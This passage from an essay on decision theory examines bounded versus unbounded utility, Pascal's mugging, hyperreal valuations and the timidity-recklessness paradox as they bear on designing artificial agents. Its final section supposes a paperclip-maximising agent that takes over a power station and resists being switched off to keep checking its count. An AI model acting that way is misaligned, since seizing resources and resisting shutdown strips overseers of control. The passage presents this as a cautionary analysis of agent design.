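Their argument supports a condition somewhat weaker than a bound, which they call Limitedness: there is no infinite sequence of prospects in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a common baseline. This allows some infinite differences in value. For example, someone whose only options are the aquarium, the park and staying at home might prefer any chance of the aquarium, however small, to the certainty of the park. Those preferences are lexical, so no real-valued utility function represents them, but they satisfy Limitedness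 because the doubling soon ends.

### Ways to keep unbounded values

An agent could value outcomes without limit if its lotteries were restricted so that very good outcomes were always improbable enough to keep expected utility finite. For example, if a prize of 2ⁿ has probability 2/3ⁿ instead of 1/2ⁿ, the expected utility is 4, even though the prizes have no upper limit. Finite mixtures of such lotteries also have finite expectations, and the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms use only finite mixtures. *Utility need not be bounded* revises Savage's axioms along these lines, allowing unbounded utilities but only the better-behaved infinite gambles.

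The drawback is that the agent's values then constrain its beliefs. In the extinction example, it can no longer consider all risks between 0 and 1 per cent equally likely. If its probability density is instead proportional to the risk, which makes very low risks unlikely, the civilisation's expected lifespan is a finite 200 years. But the agent has no evidence for this more pessimistic view and would adopt it because long futures are valuable, which is an odd reason to consider them improbable. It must also assign zero probability to being offered a real St Petersburg ticket, since even a one-in-a-trillion chance makes its expected utility infinite.

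A more systematic version penalises hypotheses under which the agent has enormous influence. If its choice would make a difference of S units under some hypothesis, and S is above 1, the agent divides that hypothesis's weight by S. Each hypothesis then contributes no more than its original weight to the comparison of two policies, and these weights add up to at most 1. This deals with the mugger, because his promises lose credibility in proportion to their size.

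But the penalty also makes the agent slow to believe real evidence of high stakes. To overcome a penalty of 10¹⁰⁰, the agent needs about 332 bits of evidence, which it could get by seeing someone correctly predict 332 coin tosses. For a number such as 3^^^3, an exponential tower of more than seven trillion threes, it could never gather enough evidence. Another objection is that high stakes don't require unusual influence. If one person's choice could affect 3^^^3 people, there could also be 3^^^3 people making ordinary, correlated choices, with just as much at stake overall.

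Weakening dominance is simpler. The agent could treat all lotteries with infinite expectations as equally good, so that L is no better than itself. But it would be indifferent between a St Petersburg ticket and a one-in-a-million chance of one. If it used a universal prior, every policy might have an infinite expectation, in which case it would be indifferent between all policies.

Ord makes finer distinctions by using hyperreal numbers, which include infinite and infinitely small quantities. An infinite sequence of real numbers specifies each hyperreal, and the sequence 1, 2, 3, … specifies an infinite number called ω. Ord adds up the St Petersburg lottery's contributions in order of utility. The sum up to utility n is log₂ n rounded down, so the lottery is worth log₂ ω rounded down. A half chance of playing the lottery is worth half as much, as it should be, and any positive real probability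 of getting utility ω is worth more than the lottery. The continuity axiom therefore fails unless it allows infinitely small probabilities.

This method gives some lotteries no definite value. Two sequences specify the same hyperreal if they agree on a "large" set of positions, and an ultrafilter determines which sets are large. There are many ultrafilters, and nobody can fully specify one. The running totals of Christiano's alternating lottery are 0.5, −0.25, 0.875, −0.8125 and so on, so whether its value is positive or negative depends on the ultrafilter. Ord prefers to call claims that depend on the ultrafilter indeterminate, which avoids the contradiction but leaves the agent without a preference between that lottery and X₀.

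Infinite values don't help Lin either. Russell and Isaacs point out that no price for her ticket can be right in any number system. A price no higher than some finite sum is too low, and a price above every finite sum is too high because the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount. Ord accepts this and would give up the relevant version of the sure-thing principle in infinite cases. Ord also concedes that the theory is fanatical, since an arbitrarily small chance of an infinite good beats any finite good, and suggests limiting how much morality can demand of people. That limit may help a person, who is allowed to do less than the best, but it doesn't help define an agent that always maximises.

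In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people can stop using decision theory when it breaks down at huge values, since they managed without it for most of history. This advice is more useful to people than to designers of agents, who have to replace decision theory with something else.

### What a bound gives up

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a series of offers from the devil. You have a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in 10²¹ of living for 10^50,000 years, and otherwise you die that night.

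Any way of ranking such prospects must have one of three unattractive features:

- Timidity: sometimes no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- Recklessness: for any sure prize and any positive probability, however small, there is a larger finite prize that is worth taking at those odds.
- Intransitivity: A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

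If an agent is not timid, some series of trades like the devil's takes it from a certain prize to an arbitrarily improbable one, and each trade is an improvement. By transitivity, the last prospect is then better than the first, so the agent is reckless. An agent that maximises expected utility is reckless if its utility has no upper limit and timid if it has one.

Suppose utility runs from 0 to 1, and an agent has 0.99 for certain. It is offered a gamble with a 2 per cent chance of leaving it with nothing. However good the prize is, the gamble's expected utility is at most 0.98, so the agent refuses. If it had only 0.5, it would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent for a prize worth the maximum. An agent whose utility for T years is 1 − exp(−T/100) accepts the devil's first three trades, which give it a 99.7 per cent chance of 1,000 years. It then refuses to let that chance fall to 99.6 per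 cent for any number of years.

Yudkowsky finds bounded utility functions unacceptable. An agent with one will at some point prefer a 50 per cent chance of 10³³ units of fun to a 49.99 per cent chance of 3^^^3 units, and Yudkowsky calls such an artificial bound "the wrong morality". Yudkowsky also protests that "the utility function is not up for grabs", meaning that a theorist can't change what an agent wants to make the mathematics easier. Ord agrees that it would be rash to revise our values in finite cases because of difficulties with infinite ones.

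As the objection says, a bound is a substantive claim about values. But a bounded utility function can still rank a longer life above a shorter one in every case, as 1 − exp(−T/100) does for a life of length T. The bound changes the agent's attitude to gambles, and Christiano's proofs show that someone with unbounded values has no consistent attitude to all gambles for a theorist to preserve. The theorist has to give up some assumption, though it could be one of the dominance principles rather than unboundedness.

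Another drawback of timidity, according to Beckstead and Thomas, is that the value of adding lives here can depend on how many people flourish in places the agent can't affect. Suppose there is a small chance that a remote galaxy is full of flourishing people. Option C would create a vast population here only in that case. Option B would create a population a trillion times smaller, in a different case that is a trillion times less probable. An agent that values flourishing lives up to a limit may prefer B, because C adds people only when the total is already close to the limit, so they add little value.

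Another drawback of bounded utility is extreme caution at ordinary odds. Suppose a coin toss gives you 10¹⁰ years of happiness on heads and an hour of misery on tails. You could raise the prize to 10⁸⁰ years by accepting one more second of misery on tails. An agent with bounded utility declines if the utility of 10¹⁰ years is already close enough to the upper limit.

A lower limit on value has stranger effects. If the limit is −1, an agent whose situation has a value of −0.99 would accept a 98 per cent chance of any amount of further suffering for a 2 per cent chance of an outcome with value 0. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of lower limits, since additional years of misery don't seem to become less bad as they accumulate.

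Recklessness causes problems even for agents that don't maximise expected utility. Starting from any prize x₀, a reckless agent can find a prize x₁ such that a half chance of x₁ beats x₀, then a prize x₂ such that a quarter chance of x₂ beats x₁, and so on. A lottery that gives each xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ alone, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. The lottery is therefore better than every one of its prizes. A reckless agent also prefers any chance of an infinite prize to any finite prize for certain, because it would accept the same odds for a large enough finite prize.

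People may be poor judges of these cases. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which people would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than to save 2,000. That is an equally good reason to distrust the feeling that the devil's last offer is absurd and the feeling that each trade is obviously worthwhile. The arguments from dominance and sure losses don't depend on imagining large numbers, and they favour a limit.

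### What a bounded agent still does

A bound on utility makes an artificial agent safer mainly by preventing it from staking everything on an arbitrarily small chance. If its utility runs from 0 to 1 and a safe plan gives it 0.9, it rejects every gamble with more than a 10 per cent chance of ending at 0, however large a reward a mugger promises.

How much protection a bound on utility gives depends on where it is set. Any bound, however large, satisfies De Blanc's theorem. But if everything humanity now has is worth a billionth of the agent's utility range, the agent will risk all of it for a slightly better than one-in-a-billion chance of reaching the maximum. To prevent this, designers would have to set the bound close to what safe plans can achieve, which means deciding in advance how much good is nearly enough.

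Even a low limit on utility doesn't make an agent stop. Suppose an agent's utility is 1 if it has made at least 1,000 paperclips and 0 otherwise. Once it has made them, it is 99.9999 per cent sure of its count, so it can still raise its expected utility by up to one millionth by recounting them, guarding them and making spares. Since nothing else matters to it, it will take over a power station if that raises its probability of success by one in ten million. It will resist being switched off for the same reason, if staying on would let it keep checking.

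Beckstead and Thomas describe a similar preoccupation with improbable failures in a society where everyone is flourishing. Its historians are almost certain that the past was good too, but they can't rule out a conspiracy to conceal past horrors. The society can either modestly benefit everyone if the past was good, or benefit only a few people if the conspiracy was real. If the past was good, total value is so close to the limit that helping everyone adds almost nothing. A bounded agent may therefore choose to help the few people, even though it is almost certain that there was no conspiracy.
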